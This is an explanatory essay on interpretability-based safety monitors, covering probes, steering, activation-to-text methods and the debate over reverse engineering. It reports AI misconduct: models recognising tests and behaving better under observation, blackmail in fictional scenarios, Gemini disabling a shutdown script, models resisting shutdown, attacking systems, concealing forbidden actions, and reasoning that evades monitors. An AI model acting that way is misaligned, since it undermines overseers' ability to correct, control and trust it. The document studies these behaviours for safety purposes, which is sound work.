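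Sensitivity is harder to measure on live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unnoticed. Anthropic therefore paid people to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack obtained them for all eight. This is good evidence that defeating the full system takes a lot of effort, though only for one kind of harm and for the attackers who took part. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

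Neither company's paper measures whether an old probe still works on a retrained model. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and used activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final system, which suggests that developers build a new probe for each model. They can reuse their labelled examples, so training the new probe takes little work, but they have to repeat the tests to find its error rates.

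These systems show that developers can use a model's activations in deployment. They are much weaker evidence that reverse engineering is useful, because a probe does not explain how the model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) classifies such monitors as a use of model internals and reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that tries to explain behaviour.

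### Investigating a model before release

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind also recount how Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic tests its models for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's intentions, such as blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of these tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests, so the result might not apply to real use.

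Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They also tried SAE features, but the best direction came from comparing activations on a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues found this striking because they would have expected years of work on SAEs to provide a better one for such an abstract concept.

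The 8% figure is hard to interpret because the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility and think it unlikely. They also report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. The experiment is good evidence that a score of 0% was too reassuring, but 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. This evidence is enough for an investigation, which has to show developers where to look, but would not be enough for an automatic safeguard.

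Investigators can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its activations. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving mathematics problems that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. DeepMind's researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning text written before acting, and found that the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models reportedly still resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

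### Translating activations into text

SAEs and attribution graphs leave researchers with lists and diagrams to interpret. A newer group of methods turns an activation directly into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation:

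activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. This resembles an SAE, except that the information passes through text instead of a short list of features. If the activation contains the concept "this looks like a test", a description that mentions it should allow a better reconstruction than one that leaves it out.

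Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could use the method did better than those that could not. The agents could succeed even without access to the model's training data, so this test was more realistic than audits in which investigators can search that data for clues.

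Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct the activation, whether or not they are true or even understandable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which a statement about the weather stood for something else. The first model could also add plausible details that the second ignores. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied, but an investigator still needs independent evidence before believing any one description.

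The method also takes more compute than a probe, because a full language model has to write each description. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a simpler alternative. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number at a later stage of a computation changes when each number at an earlier stage changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one fixed linear map for each layer, which researchers use to read out words related to an activation. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so in October 2026 Anthropic described a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results. This version identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

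Anthropic now uses text-translation tools on live systems as well as in audits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company bases some production monitors on them, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As an additional check, they can still catch problems that other monitors miss. But a false description could raise a false alarm, so the arithmetic for rare events applies to these tools too.

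Other monitors check for misconduct by the model rather than the user. Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire says this works in real time and at scale, but it sells interpretability tools, so independent results would be useful.

### A diagnostic scan for AI

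The laboratories' current methods do far less than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for in April 2025. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes the equivalent of a brain scan for models. Developers would scan a finished model for tendencies to deceive people or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, then correct what they found and scan again.

Amodei's main argument is that behaviour is poor evidence about a model that might be deceptive, just as asking a suspected terrorist about their plans is unlikely to settle the matter. He also argues that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trying them, whereas knowledge of the model's internals might let them block whole classes at once. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this stage within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect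 most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely capable AI could arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

The reasons for wanting such a scan are stronger than the evidence that it was close. Amodei cited the discovery of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the concepts at most, and fewer if dead features are excluded. Amodei also cited an exercise in which several teams found a problem that colleagues had planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help find a problem when investigators know there is one. A clean scan would have to show that no problem exists, which is much harder.

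### Giving up on full reverse engineering

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had abandoned complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. SAEs still left large errors, which showed no sign of disappearing. Ablations were hard to interpret because models compensate for missing components. Newer models also work in many steps, use tools and generate text partly at random, so their computations are harder to trace than a single next-token prediction. The group suspects that models have some clear structure that explains their main behaviours, along with many small, messy rules that nobody has made much progress on.

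The group now starts with a practical goal and chooses a "proxy task", a problem in current models that lets them measure progress towards that goal. One example is making Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave as if it were not being tested, because developers will need to evaluate future models that also recognise tests. The group then tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing. They regret spending much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, since it was unclear what the greater accuracy would let anyone do.

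Part of their reasoning is that, in deployment, every additional component brings another setting to choose and more code that can contain mistakes, and that nobody will use a method that is too complicated. The probes in Gemini and Claude fit this view, although even there the simplest linear probe did not work well enough on long prompts.

One reader objected that people rarely know in advance how a major discovery will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its uses within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argue that the field already has plenty of such work and that an additional researcher would usually achieve more by working on a practical problem.

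### The defence of the ambitious programme

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days, in a personal capacity. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can take many experiments and give a misleading picture. A proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to fail.

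Gao agrees that researchers need measurable feedback but thinks the ambitious programme can provide it. One test is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and see whether the model still performs well. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he says that the 2022 circuit for choosing the right name contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while recent circuits for tasks of similar difficulty contain about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from small models that OpenAI trained to be interpretable.

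A commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. Another commenter defended the programme, arguing that practical methods may work only up to a point. If developers find a warning signal and train the model until the signal disappears, the training may hide the problem instead of fixing it. Understanding the cause of the problem would give them a better chance of removing it.

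This last argument is the best reason to continue with ambitious work, because it describes how a low-compute probe could become less reliable the more developers depend on it. Newer results on neurons have also made the programme look somewhat more promising. Tigges and colleagues did fairly well on a limited version of Gao's test when they simulated neurons from descriptions of them, though passing it for a whole model would be much harder. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

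### Anthropic's shift to nearer goals

Anthropic's interpretability team moved closer to DeepMind's position in 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses more on work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This change came roughly a year before the end of 2027, the latest date for Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems.

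Lindsey puts more emphasis than Nanda and colleagues on how urgently developers now need interpretability. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour. They often need evidence from the model's internal state, because the text it writes may leave out the reason.

He also expects monitors that read only text to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

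The UK government's AI Security Institute shares this concern. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical approach to monitoring as using one leading AI model to review the actions and written reasoning of another. The institute found in its own tests that several properties that make this possible are weakening. If the trend continues, developers will need methods that examine activations, even if the first ones are imperfect.

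But the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Of the five requirements, this most affects the need to know the error rate on new kinds of input. Developers can reduce the compute a monitor uses by choosing a smaller probe, and can reduce false alarms by adding a second stage, but they can't measure its errors on an attack or a form of misconduct that nobody has yet seen.
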